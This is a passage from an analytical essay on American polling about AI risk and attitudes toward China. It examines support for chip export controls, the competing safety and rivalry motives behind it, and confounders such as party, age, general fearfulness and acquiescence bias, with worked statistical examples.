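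So the reply is right about attitudes to China. Choosing safety rules over speed shows that a person would accept restraint at home, but it is weak evidence of whether that person would sell China chips or trust its government. Still, the order of priorities is what matters to a president deciding whether to slow American companies down. Most Americans put safety first, as they also did when Quinnipiac asked about staying at the forefront of AI innovation.

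### What the worried themselves chose

Goddard, Landymore, Swartz, Balara and Labow report no result that compares worried with unworried people on falling behind China. In Fox's poll, 63% of voters were concerned about AI and 80% favoured careful development, so at least 43% held both views. This means that at least roughly two thirds of concerned voters favoured careful development, but the share among unconcerned voters could be anywhere from nearly half to all. Voters in that poll also did not have to accept falling behind China to choose careful development.

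Vigers and Lall come closest to the missing comparison, but they report trust rather than worry. Among people who put the rules first, 30% trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who put speed first. The gap makes it look as if people who distrust AI choose very differently from people who trust it.

Most people who trusted AI also chose the rules. If 80% of adults chose the rules and 30% of those trusted AI, then about 24% of all adults did both. Since 31% of all adults trusted AI, about 77% of people who trusted it chose the rules, compared with about 81% of everyone else. The difference was larger for speed, which about 16% of people who trusted AI chose, compared with about 6% of everyone else. Distrust therefore goes with less support for speed. But someone can doubt that AI makes fair decisions without fearing that it will destroy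 humanity, and Gallup's question did not mention China.

Age groups are no better as a substitute, because which group is more worried depends on the question. Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 were more concerned about AI's pace than people aged 60 or older, but in the AI Policy Institute's June poll the oldest voters were the most concerned about AI. In Pew's survey, only 26% of adults under 30 called American leadership highly important, against 56% of those aged 65 and over. Worry therefore seems to go with caring less about the race if Pew's survey is paired with the poll Ortutay and Sanders report, but not if it is paired with the AI Policy Institute's.

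Worried and unworried people have less room to differ when four fifths of a sample choose the same answer. Politico's question about falling behind divided its respondents, so breaking down the answers by whether people think AI could destroy humanity would be a much better test.

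## Export controls: support for reasons of safety and of rivalry

Export controls can cover the advanced chips that developers use to train and run large models, the machines that make those chips, cloud access to American chips, and finished models. People who fear the technology may support controls because fewer developers could then build something dangerous, while people who mainly want to beat China may support them because Chinese companies and armed forces would fall behind. Supporting controls therefore doesn't by itself show that someone is hawkish toward China.

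Opposing export controls doesn't make someone a dove, either. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, still supports selling chips to China, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). A hawk could agree with him, because the United States has some power over Chinese companies that depend on American chips.

Even a poll that compared worry about AI with support for export controls would be hard to interpret. If worried people supported controls more, they might want to hold China back, or they might want to limit dangerous AI everywhere and see China as a place to start. We would need to know their reasons, and pollsters seldom ask for them.

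### Which controls people support

Polls that describe a specific control usually find about three fifths in favour and far fewer against. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,053 people whether to restrict Chinese companies' use of American cloud computing, and whether to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries. AIPI dates the survey 3 May without giving a year, but it was probably 2024, because one question mentions chip controls that the Biden administration brought in "last year". Another AIPI poll, of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, also covered model exports, TIME reported. In November 2024, Axios reported that a poll of 4,005 adults by the firm Morning Consult and the industry group TechNet had found 62% in favour of banning exports of AI products to hostile countries.

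By 2026 the argument was mostly about chips. In May, YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Respondents first chose between selling AI chips to China and prohibiting sales, and could then switch to selling only chips a year or two behind the best. The final split was 58% for no sales, 33% for selling only the older chips and 9% for selling the most advanced.

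On 18 June, AIPI asked 1,023 likely voters about three bills (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026; margin of error 3.9 points). Voters heard that the Chip Security Act would make exporters add checks and report signs that chips were going to "banned countries or users". They heard that the MATCH Act would hold companies in allied nations to American rules against selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and that the AI OVERWATCH Act would strengthen Congress's oversight of exports to "countries of concern".

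| Source | Date of poll | Control | Support–oppose | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | May, probably 2024 | Restrict Chinese access to American cloud computing | 61–10 | 76% | 49% |
| AIPI | May, probably 2024 | Ban exports of powerful models to adversaries | 64–13 | 76% | 60% |
| TIME | June 2024 | Ban exports of powerful models to adversaries | 63–14 | 73% | 59% |
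| American Compass | May 2026 | Ban all sales of AI chips to China | 58–42 | 67% | 50% |
| AIPI | June 2026 | Chip Security Act | 60–15 | 68% | 57% |
| AIPI | June 2026 | MATCH Act | 63–14 | 77% | 59% |
| AIPI | June 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act | 66–13 | 72% | 63% |

Republicans are more supportive in every row, by between 9 and 27 points. In the June 2026 poll, the gap was widest, at 18 points, for the MATCH Act, the only bill whose description named China. When AIPI asked the same voters whether to restrict chip sales when national security required it or to help American companies sell more, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats chose restriction. Perhaps voters in both parties want to keep powerful AI from enemies, and Republicans are also more hostile to China. But the MATCH Act also imposes rules on allies' companies, which may put some Democrats off. The sample also included only about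 350 people from each party, so the difference between an 18-point gap and an 11-point gap could be chance.

The support is also less firm than the table suggests. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, in which the question included no arguments and offered a neutral answer. Only 40% approved of restricting China's access to critical technologies such as AI, 17% disapproved, and 44% did neither. YouGov's *Policy Support*, a May 2025 survey, found 37% opposed to ending limits on where American AI chips could be sold, 30% in favour and 34% unsure. Many people seem to have no settled view of export controls until a pollster explains them.

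Digital Watch's *US public supports stricter AI regulation and accountability for tech companies* describes a poll in which voters favoured restricting Chinese access to American cloud computing by 73% to 9%, well above AIPI's 61%. AIPI's question about models included arguments for a ban based on both safety and rivalry. Respondents heard that Chinese access was dangerous and that China's progress depended on American technology, and also that terrorists could use American models for cyber and biological attacks. They could have supported the ban because of China, terrorists or both.

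Comparisons between groups can also be distorted when one group has more people who are unsure. AIPI's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026) reports that 69% of men and 53% of women supported the Chip Security Act. 15% of each group opposed it, but twice as many women as men had no opinion. Women were slightly more likely than men (70% to 64%) to put the general aim of keeping powerful AI from America's enemies ahead of faster innovation. If people worried about AI were likewise less sure about an unfamiliar bill, they would look more dovish than they are.

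News about Nvidia makes polls from late 2026 harder to interpret. PBS News' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026) notes that the company's chips were already central to the race with China when a scandal over Huang's personal conduct broke that November. Within days, Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026) reported that voters wanted Nvidia's chip sales to China paused and broadly supported government investigations of Nvidia, Huang and Trump. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,633 citizens whether the United States should sell AI technology to China, right after asking what they knew about Huang and Nvidia. Anger at the company could raise support for a ban in such polls without any change in what people think about AI.

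### Supporters who aren't hawkish about other things

Many people who back export controls oppose large cuts to trade with China. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,025 adults by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos. In the poll, 70% wanted to prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, and 62% opposed significantly reducing trade. At least 32% of adults (70 + 62 − 100) therefore held both views.

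The same arithmetic gives a stronger result for Democrats in American Compass's survey. About 57% of them wanted to encourage Chinese companies to invest and build factories in the United States, and 88% would withhold at least the most advanced chips from China, so at least 45% held both views.

Many supporters of chip controls don't care much about the race either. A quarter of American Compass's respondents said that AI was not a race and that everyone benefits from technological progress, about the least hawkish answer the question allowed. Only 9% of the sample would sell China the most advanced chips, so at least 16% of all voters, nearly two thirds of those who rejected the idea of a race, would still withhold them.

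American Compass nevertheless counts opposition to chip exports as one of three signs of a "China hawk", along with seeing China as a rival or adversary and opposing Chinese investment. By this definition, 39% of voters were hawks. But 58% wanted a complete chip ban, so at least 19% of voters, about a third of the ban's supporters, wanted the ban without being hawks. Even among the hawks, 55% wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation with China, and only 24% wanted him to push the two economies further apart.

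Fear of AI is only one possible reason for people who like trade to make an exception for chips. Someone can welcome Chinese factories and still want the Chinese military to stay weak, which is a hawkish reason for a narrow ban. Seven in ten of American Compass's respondents thought the Chinese Communist Party controlled both the country's private companies and its armed forces, so that helping one could help the other. The overlaps show that people often support controls without being generally hostile to China, but not that they do so because they worry about AI.

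### The reasons people give

American Compass asked for reasons from the 909 respondents who would ban all chip sales or allow only older chips. It offered three arguments and the option of rejecting them all. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime like the Chinese Communist Party. Another 18% chose the argument that China steals American companies' technology and then pushes them out, and 17% chose the need for the biggest possible lead in a race. The remaining 21% rejected all three.

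This is surprising, because the survey's case for a ban stressed America's lead and the Chinese market and didn't mention danger. Respondents seem to have already had that concern, or at least to have recognised it when they saw it. Only 26% of those who would sell older chips chose the argument about danger, 18 points fewer than among supporters of a complete ban, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. So among people who favour some restriction, those who think of AI as dangerous tend to want tighter restrictions.

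But the argument about danger combines two beliefs, that AI is dangerous and that the Chinese government is a particularly bad owner of it. It could be chosen by people who want nobody to build these systems or by people who would be happy for American companies to build them. American Compass also asked the question only of people who supported restrictions. Many of those who would sell China the best chips may also think AI is dangerous, though they make up only 9% of the sample.

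The AIPI poll that TIME reported comes closer to separating safety from rivalry as motives. Half of the voters wanted the United States to use its lead in AI to impose safety limits and demanding tests everywhere, so that no country could build a powerful system. Only 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible, outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. In the same survey, 63% wanted to ban model exports to adversaries like China. At least 40% of voters, nearly two thirds of the ban's supporters, therefore wanted the ban without choosing to race ahead of China.

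That result suggests that much of the support for controls in 2024 was about the technology. However, the option to prevent any country from building powerful AI was not dovish in the ordinary sense, because it relied on American superiority to impose limits on everyone else. AIPI, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, also chose the wording, and "safety restrictions and aggressive testing" sounds more responsible than speed.

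Republicans support export controls more than Democrats do, and much of that gap probably comes from how they see China. In AIPI's May survey, 73% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and Republicans were 16 points more supportive of banning model exports. By June 2026 Democrats had become the more concerned party, by 61% to 52%, but Republicans were still 11 points more supportive of limits on sharing AI with adversaries. If worry about AI explained the Republican lead, it should have disappeared when Republicans became the less worried party, but it fell by only about a third. However, the questions about controls differed, and the May survey had a margin of error of 4.9 points for the whole sample and more for each party.

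The May survey also offers one of the few firm findings on whether the same people want both to slow AI and to restrict China's access to it. Among its Republicans, 76% agreed that it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, and 76% wanted to cut Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, so at least 52% held both views. Many of the voters in Change Research's 2025 survey similarly favoured both strict AI rules at home and slower AI progress in China.

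### Machine-learning researchers

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known survey of people who build AI, which measured how important they thought it was to manage various issues, not whether they supported export controls. The respondents were 524 researchers with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each saw five issues, drawn at random from a list of thirteen, and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

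Researchers gave most of the issues a score of about 2.5, but they gave "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" only 1.77, the lowest on the list. The American public had given it 2.52 in a 2018 survey.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the low score may come from the phrasing. A researcher could think the risks of competition are real but doubt that "careful management" by companies and governments would reduce them. The score is also weak evidence about hawkishness, because the item was about reducing the risks of competition. A dove who fears an arms race would rate it highly, and so might a hawk who thinks the main risk is that China will win.

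Researchers with undergraduate degrees from China rated the issue 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those with American degrees and 1.59 for those with European degrees. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance.

These researchers also weren't a sample of people who fear catastrophe. Although 68% wanted AI safety to be a higher priority, as a group they rated keeping AI systems in line with human values as less important than the public did. They answered in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and only 17% of those invited took part. The survey shows that specialists and the public ranked US-China competition very differently, but not whether a specialist who expects catastrophe supports chip controls today.

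### The dispute among people who warn of catastrophe

Published arguments by people who expect AI catastrophe show that this fear can lead to either position on export controls. AIPI supports them. Its *New Polling* (2026) gives the institute's purpose as reducing the catastrophic risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mark Beall, who runs government affairs at its sister lobbying group, adds that powerful AI "cannot fall into the wrong hands". Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who in September 2026 called on American companies to slow down together, has also argued repeatedly for keeping advanced chips from China.

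Someone can consistently want to slow AI development at home and deny chips to China if export controls give the United States more time. A country needs a long lead to delay for testing without falling behind. An agreement would also involve fewer parties if only a few American companies were at the frontier. On this view, people support controls because they are worried about AI, and would have less reason to if AI were safe.

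Supporters motivated by safety don't always say so in public. When AIPI (2026) announced its results on the three chip bills, its director, Daniel Colson, concluded that voters see advanced chips "primarily as a national security concern". The poll could hardly have shown otherwise, because its questions about priorities set national security against innovation or sales and never offered fear of losing control of AI as a reason. A campaigner may find it easier to win votes for a safety measure by presenting it as a defence against China, but this makes it harder to distinguish supporters motivated by safety from those motivated by rivalry.

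Others fear that treating China as a rival will bring about the race they want to avoid. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing exposes the United States to three dangers. China might win. The competition might start a war, because each side would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Humanity might also lose control of AI, because countries in a hurry would neglect safety. Rendall and colleagues think China does "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and want the United States to improve safety, by itself and with others, and to avoid provoking China.

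If they are right about provocation, chip controls could do harm if they succeed in slowing China. The further China fell behind, the more its leaders would have to fear from an American lead, and the less reason they would have to trust an American offer to slow down together. A ban might also fail to set China back. In its question about cloud computing, AIPI told respondents of the objection that restrictions would push Chinese companies toward local hardware and speed up China's chip industry.

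The two sides disagree mainly about two questions of fact, which are whether China would race even without export controls and what the United States would do with a longer lead. If China would race anyway, controls provoke little extra racing and the time gained is valuable, but otherwise they may help create the danger they are supposed to reduce. On the second question, Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A lead used to accelerate innovation gives no extra time for safety, so people who support controls for safety reasons have to hope that someone with different priorities decides how to use it.

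The argument that export controls buy time seems sound, but it depends on AI development also slowing at home, which the controls do not cause. Someone who supports the controls but not a domestic slowdown is hard to distinguish from a hawk, even if they fear an AI catastrophe.

### Questions that would separate the motives

A pollster could ask supporters of a chip ban whether they would give it up in exchange for an AI slowdown that both countries accepted and inspectors could verify. Someone who backs the ban mainly because they think AI is dangerous has a good reason to accept, since the deal would slow the most dangerous work in both countries. Someone who backs it to keep America ahead has less reason to accept, because the United States would lose an advantage.

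The question needs wording that separates distrust from rivalry. A worried person might refuse because they doubt inspectors would catch cheating, or because more chips in China would make cheating easier. The pollster should ask separately how far people trust the inspections, and offer a version in which China gets chips only for data centres that inspectors can visit.

It would also help to ask respondents whether the same limits should apply to friendly countries. If the worry is about the technology, a careless developer in an allied country is a danger too. A respondent who would restrict chip sales to China but not to any other country is probably worried about China itself, although they might reasonably think Chinese developers are more reckless than most.

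When asking about the argument that export controls buy time, pollsters could tell respondents that a ban would put American companies two years further ahead, then ask whether the companies should use those years to test their systems or to extend their lead. Pollsters should also ask opponents of controls, since some may oppose a ban because they fear it would start a race.

To separate worry about AI from worry about China, pollsters would have to measure worry about AI itself before mentioning China. American Compass instead asked how much Chinese progress in AI concerned people in six areas, including superintelligence and the military. The same 1,000 voters also gave their views on chips, Chinese investment and China as a rival, so an analyst could still use the data to check whether those most concerned about Chinese superintelligence want a chip ban even when they would welcome a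 Chinese factory.

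## Party, general fearfulness and answering habits as hidden causes

An analyst who makes the missing table might find that people worried about AI are ten points more hawkish toward China than everyone else. Fear of AI could have caused that gap, but so could something else that worried people have in common. A confounder is a third factor, such as party, that affects both attitudes and so can create, hide or even reverse a link between them. A factor that shapes views of China but is unrelated to worry about AI does not distort the link.

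### Party

Americans are more divided by party over China than they used to be. In July 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 2,148 adults whether the United States should pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit its power. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 53% chose cooperation, up from 40% in 2024, and 44% chose limiting China's power. Support for cooperation was 66% among Democrats, 56% among independents and 33% among Republicans. The gap between the two parties was the widest since the Council first asked the question in 2006.

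How much party distorts the link between AI worry and hawkishness depends on the share of each party that is worried. In an invented sample of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 45% of worried Democrats and 35% of unworried Democrats are hawkish, compared with 75% of worried Republicans and 65% of unworried Republicans. Within each party, the worried are more hawkish by ten percentage points, but the gap between worried and unworried people in the whole sample can be quite different.

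| Number worried | Hawkish among all the worried | Hawkish among all the unworried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 Democrats, 65 Republicans | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| 70 Democrats, 60 Republicans | 59% | 52% | +7 points |
| 85 Democrats, 40 Republicans | 55% | 59% | −4 points |

In the bottom row, 85 of the 125 worried people are Democrats and 60 of the 75 unworried people are Republicans. Democrats are less hawkish than Republicans whether or not they worry, so the totals alone make worried people look slightly dovish, even though they are the more hawkish group within each party. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

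When the gap is the same in both parties, the result for the whole sample is

overall gap = gap within each party + party difference in hawkishness × (Republican share of the worried − Republican share of the unworried)

In the bottom row, this comes to 10 + 30 × (0.32 − 0.80), or about −4. If worry were unrelated to hawkishness within each party, the first term would be zero and any remaining gap would be due to party alone.

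The invented 30-point difference between the parties is close to the real one. In the Council's 2025 survey, 63% of Republicans wanted to limit China's power, compared with about a third of Democrats. The party difference in worry about AI is less clear. In a YouGov survey reported by the radio station WIOD (*Poll*, 2023), almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans thought AI might someday threaten the existence of the human race. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and still called AI "not a polarized issue". Politico's poll a year later found a ten-point gap between Harris and Trump voters.

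Other questions now divide people more. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of liberals has since risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely moved. The difference is wider still in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising* (2026), which reports how many people in each party call AI's risks "very serious". The fifth column of the table below applies the formula to these results, assuming two groups of equal size, a 30-point difference in hawkishness and no link between worry and hawkishness within either group.

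| Worry about AI | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap created by party alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might threaten the human race | 2023 | 75% | 78% | +1 point | WIOD |
| Advancing too quickly | 2026 | 68% | 56% | −4 points | YouGov |
| Could end humanity | 2026 | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | −5 points | YouGov |
| Risks very serious | 2026 | 53% | 29% | −7 points | YouGov |

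So party barely mattered as a confounder in 2023, but by 2026 it could make worried people look several points more dovish than a comparison within parties would show. The distortion grows as the parties differ more in hawkishness. The poll that asked about AI's pace also asked about raising the defence budget from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion, which YouGov reports 65% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats favoured. On that question, party alone would make people who think AI is moving too quickly about seven points less supportive than the rest.

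The distortion can also change quickly, for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2024, 78% of Democrats wanted to prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. A year later 56% did, while Republican support stayed at about 83%. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs suggests that Democrats were reacting to President Trump's version of competition and to the cost of tariffs. If the parties had been as far apart on AI's risks in both years as they were in September 2026, party alone would have made worried people one percentage point less supportive of the prohibition in 2024 and seven points less in 2025. An analyst comparing the two years might wrongly conclude that fear of AI was making people less hawkish.

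Comparing people within each party removes most, but not all, of this distortion, because the parties have factions. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that in the Council's July 2026 survey, 63% of Republicans who support Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement preferred to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation. The two groups also differ over AI. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) found that 40% of MAGA Republicans and 54% of other Republicans thought there was too little regulation of advanced technologies like AI. Among Democrats, liberals were more likely than moderates and conservatives to want more regulation (70% to 43%) and to favour cooperation with China (72% to 64%).

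Wanting AI regulation isn't the same as fearing a catastrophe. But if worry differs between Republican factions the way support for regulation does, worried people will look more dovish because of their faction, even when only Republicans are compared. A careful analyst would therefore separate MAGA supporters from other Republicans.

Kafura's figures also imply that the parties have moved closer together on China. MAGA supporters make up 61% of Republicans, so at most about 45% of all Republicans favoured cooperation in 2026. That upper limit is well above the 33% who favoured it the year before. The smaller party difference would reduce the distortions in the table above by roughly a quarter.

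### Age

Older Americans are more hawkish toward China. In *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*, Jin and Kafura (2026) report that 62% of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964) consider China's development as a world power a critical threat, compared with 34% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2013). Boomers are also more likely to support prohibiting sales of sensitive technology to China (80% to 49%). The generations differ less on the general choice between cooperating with China and limiting its power, with 48% of boomers and 59% of Generation Z preferring cooperation.

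If older people were also more worried about AI, age would create a positive link between worry and hawkishness, because the worried group would contain more old people and therefore more hawks. Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey is a good test because it covered both American leadership and concern about AI. The results on leadership are in Pew's analysis of the AI race, and those on concern are in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which also has results from earlier years.

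| Age | US leadership in AI extremely or very important, 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 26% | 31% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 37% | 34% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 51% | 41% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 56% | 43% | 59% | 59% |

The importance people place on American leadership rises steadily with age, but in 2026 concern about AI does not. The oldest adults are the most concerned, followed by the youngest. If the four age groups were the same size and concern were unrelated to views on leadership within each group, concerned people would be only about a tenth of a percentage point more likely than others to value American leadership highly. Age is therefore not a serious confounder for these two questions.

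Age would have been a hidden cause earlier. If concern still varied with age as it did in 2024, and views on leadership were the same as now, the gap would be almost four points. The gap has since vanished because people under 30 became much more worried while those aged 65 and over did not.

Age can be a hidden cause when worry is measured differently. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, the oldest voters were far more concerned about AI and far more supportive of export controls than those under 35. In a sample split equally between these two groups, age alone would create a gap of about eight points in support for export controls between more and less worried voters. Analysts should therefore control for age, even though it makes no difference in Pew's survey.

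### General fearfulness

Some people see danger almost everywhere. They may rate both AI and China as grave threats without connecting the two, and a table would then show that people who fear AI are more hawkish.

An April 2023 survey shows how strongly fears go together. YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI, nuclear weapons, an act of God and an alien invasion. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 17% were at least somewhat concerned about none.

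If the nine fears were unrelated, there could not be so many people concerned about everything and also so many concerned about nothing. For any one cause, the share of people concerned multiplied by the share not concerned is at most a quarter. With unrelated fears, the share concerned about everything multiplied by the share concerned about nothing would therefore be at most a quarter to the ninth power, or about one in 262,000. The actual product is 0.10 × 0.17, or 0.017, more than 4,000 times as large. Some people must be much more inclined than others to worry about extinction in general, or at least to say they do.

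China was not on that list, and party can weaken the pattern when threats are political. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026), 68% of Republicans but only 14% of Democrats saw immigration as a critical threat in July 2025, while Democrats worried most about government corruption and the weakening of American democracy. A fearful Democrat and a fearful Republican may therefore fear different things. Party could hide the effect of general fearfulness on answers about AI and China in the whole sample, and comparing people within a party could reveal it. So if worry about AI and hawkishness toward China are linked only within parties, general fearfulness may explain the link.

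The Council's survey of 10 to 21 July 2026 may be the best existing source for checking this, because it covered both AI and China. El Baz and Bach report that 51% of adults consider AI a critical threat to the vital interests of the United States in the next ten years, and Kafura reports that 41% say the same of China's territorial ambitions. The 2025 data are less useful because the Council put its AI questions to 1,022 adults in June (Smeltz and El Baz, 2025, *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*) and its China questions to a different sample in July.

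Even in the 2026 survey, an analyst would have to confirm that the same respondents answered both questions. If they did, the analyst could use the data file to calculate what share of the people who call AI a critical threat also want to limit China's power. Overall, 51% call AI a critical threat and 40% want to limit China's power, so that share could be anywhere from zero to 78%.

To separate fear of AI from general fearfulness, an analyst could average each person's ratings of threats that have little to do with AI or China, such as pandemics and asteroids. Comparing people with similar averages would show whether those who fear AI more are also more hawkish toward China. If the average included ratings of AI or China, the comparison would remove part of the attitudes being studied.

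Pollsters can also limit how many threats a person may choose. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Even somebody who fears everything can pick only three. But each choice leaves less room for the others. If a list included both AI and a war with China, people who chose AI would have one fewer pick left for China and would look less hawkish for that reason alone. This kind of question can show which threats people fear most, but it is a poor way to measure whether two fears go together.

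### The habit of agreeing

Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Respondents may do this because they are polite, tired or unsure, and "agree" is an easy answer. The same people will then be more likely to agree with both a statement about AI and another about China.

Suppose that 10% of a sample agree with every statement. Half of the other 90% agree that AI could destroy humanity, half agree that the United States must stay ahead of China, and the two views are unrelated. In the whole sample, 55% agree about AI and 32.5% agree with both statements. The apparent hawks are therefore 59% of the worried but only 50% of the unworried, a nine-point gap that comes entirely from one respondent in ten. (These numbers are invented too.)

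Pollsters can detect this habit by reversing a statement. If the second statement says instead that the United States can accept being behind China, people who agree out of habit are counted as worried doves. Only 41% of the worried then look hawkish, compared with the same 50% of the unworried, so the gap is nine points in the opposite direction. A pollster can give each version to a random half of the sample and average the two gaps, which in this case gives the correct answer of zero. The difference between the two gaps also shows how much the wording matters.

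Many questions about AI are vulnerable to this problem. For example, 84% of respondents agreed with an AI Policy Institute statement about the risk of losing control of AI and the need for Congress to act. Nobody knows how many would also have agreed that the risk was small and Congress should not act.

Comparing a one-sided statement with a question that states both sides gives some idea of how much the habit of agreeing affects answers. In a May 2026 Verasight survey, 35% agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither (*No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks*, 2026). In an NBC News poll about ten weeks earlier, 34% of registered voters said the benefits outweighed the costs and 57% said the opposite (Washington Times, 2026). If people were very prone to agreeing, many more than 34% should have agreed with Verasight's statement,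 so the habit looks weak here. But Verasight offered a neutral answer, which probably drew people from both sides and could have offset some extra agreement.

Rating scales have a similar weakness. A respondent who ticks "critical threat" for every item on a list may be frightened of everything or may just want to finish, and the answers look the same either way. Adding a few threats to the list that hardly anyone should call critical would help identify careless respondents.

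### Four checks, in order

An analyst should start with a table comparing hawkishness among worried and unworried people, without any adjustment. This is enough for a politician who wants to know what worried voters think of China, since those voters hold their views whatever the cause. But it is only a first step toward finding out whether fear of AI changes those views.

The next step is to make the same table separately for each party. In the invented example with 85 worried Democrats and 40 worried Republicans, this would replace a misleading gap of −4 points with a gap of +10 in both parties. Independents need their own table because there are too many of them to ignore and their views on China in 2025 were closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. The margins of error will be wide, so small differences between these tables mean little.

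Dividing the sample by party, age and fearfulness at once would leave only a handful of people in each group. A regression handles several factors together by fitting an equation such as

hawkishness = a + b × worry + c × Republican + d × age + e × general fearfulness

Worry is 1 for worried people and 0 for others. Republican is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats, with independents left out for simplicity. The regression coefficient b is the estimated difference in hawkishness between worried and unworried people of the same party, age and general fearfulness. With only worry and party in the equation, b would be ten points in every row of the first table, including the row where the overall gap is −4.

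A regression can't adjust for unmeasured factors, but it can help show how much the measured ones could matter. The research group Clearer Thinking used October 2025 data to predict people's overall concern about AI from their characteristics. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect, and only spirituality and being a woman had even modest predictive power. The whole model explained 8% of the variation in concern.

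Characteristics that explain 8% of the variation in concern have a correlation with it of at most 0.28, the square root of 0.08. If they also explained 20% of the variation in hawkishness, their correlation with it would be at most 0.45, and on their own they could create a correlation between the two attitudes of at most 0.28 × 0.45, or about 0.13. If each attitude divides the public in half, that is a gap of 13 points. The real distortion would usually be smaller, because a characteristic strongly related to concern may be only weakly related to hawkishness. These characteristics could therefore explain a five-point gap but not a 25-point one. Clearer Thinking's result predates the wide party differences that YouGov found in 2026, so the limit may now be higher.

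The last check is whether worry has the same link with hawkishness in both parties. Fear of AI may make Democrats want restraint and Republicans want to keep the technology from China. If worried Democrats were ten points less hawkish than other Democrats, and worried Republicans ten points more hawkish than other Republicans, a regression with a single coefficient for worry could show a link near zero. The analyst can test for this by adding a term that multiplies worry by an indicator for being Republican. Its coefficient is the gap among Republicans minus the gap among Democrats, here 20 points.

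Few polls are large enough for that test. If the gap within each party has a margin of error of about 15 points, the difference between the two gaps has a margin of about 21, so even a 20-point difference could be due to chance. A statistically insignificant result would then be only weak evidence that the parties are alike.

### Controlling for too much

Adding controls doesn't always make a regression's estimate more accurate. Fear of AI might make people more likely to think Chinese AI would be dangerous, and that belief might make them hawkish. Controlling for the belief would then hide this effect of the fear.

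Suppose 60% of people who worry about AI and 40% of those who don't believe that Chinese AI is dangerous. Suppose also that 70% of people with this belief are hawkish, compared with 20% of people without it, whether or not they worry about AI in general. Then 50% of the worried and 40% of the unworried are hawkish, so worry raises hawkishness by ten percentage points. But worried and unworried people who share the same view of Chinese AI are equally likely to be hawkish, so a regression that controlled for that view would show no effect of worry.

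The same table of numbers could also come from a confounder. People might first decide that anything Chinese is dangerous, then become both hawkish and worried about AI. In that case the analyst should control for the belief, and zero would be the right answer. Whether to control for it depends on which attitude came first, and the table can't show that. Age is a safe control because fear of AI can't change it. Party is nearly as safe, since few people have chosen a party because of AI. Trust in technology companies, support for regulation and opinions about Chinese AI are doubtful controls because fear of AI may have shaped them.

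Controlling for a consequence of both attitudes can create a misleading link between them. Worry about AI makes people more willing to slow its development, and hawkishness probably makes them less willing. People who fear AI but still oppose a slowdown must have a strong reason, and for many that reason will be China. They will therefore be unusually hawkish, even if the two attitudes are unrelated in the country as a whole. An analyst who controlled for support for a slowdown, or looked only at people who oppose one, would find this link.

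Analysts should therefore choose their controls before looking at the results, and report b with and without the doubtful ones. If b shrinks from ten points to two when they add opinions about Chinese AI, readers can see that the answer depends on how those opinions arose. Interviewing the same people twice, some months apart, would help show whether fear of AI came before or after the belief that Chinese AI is dangerous.

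## Support for military AI among people who see AI as risky

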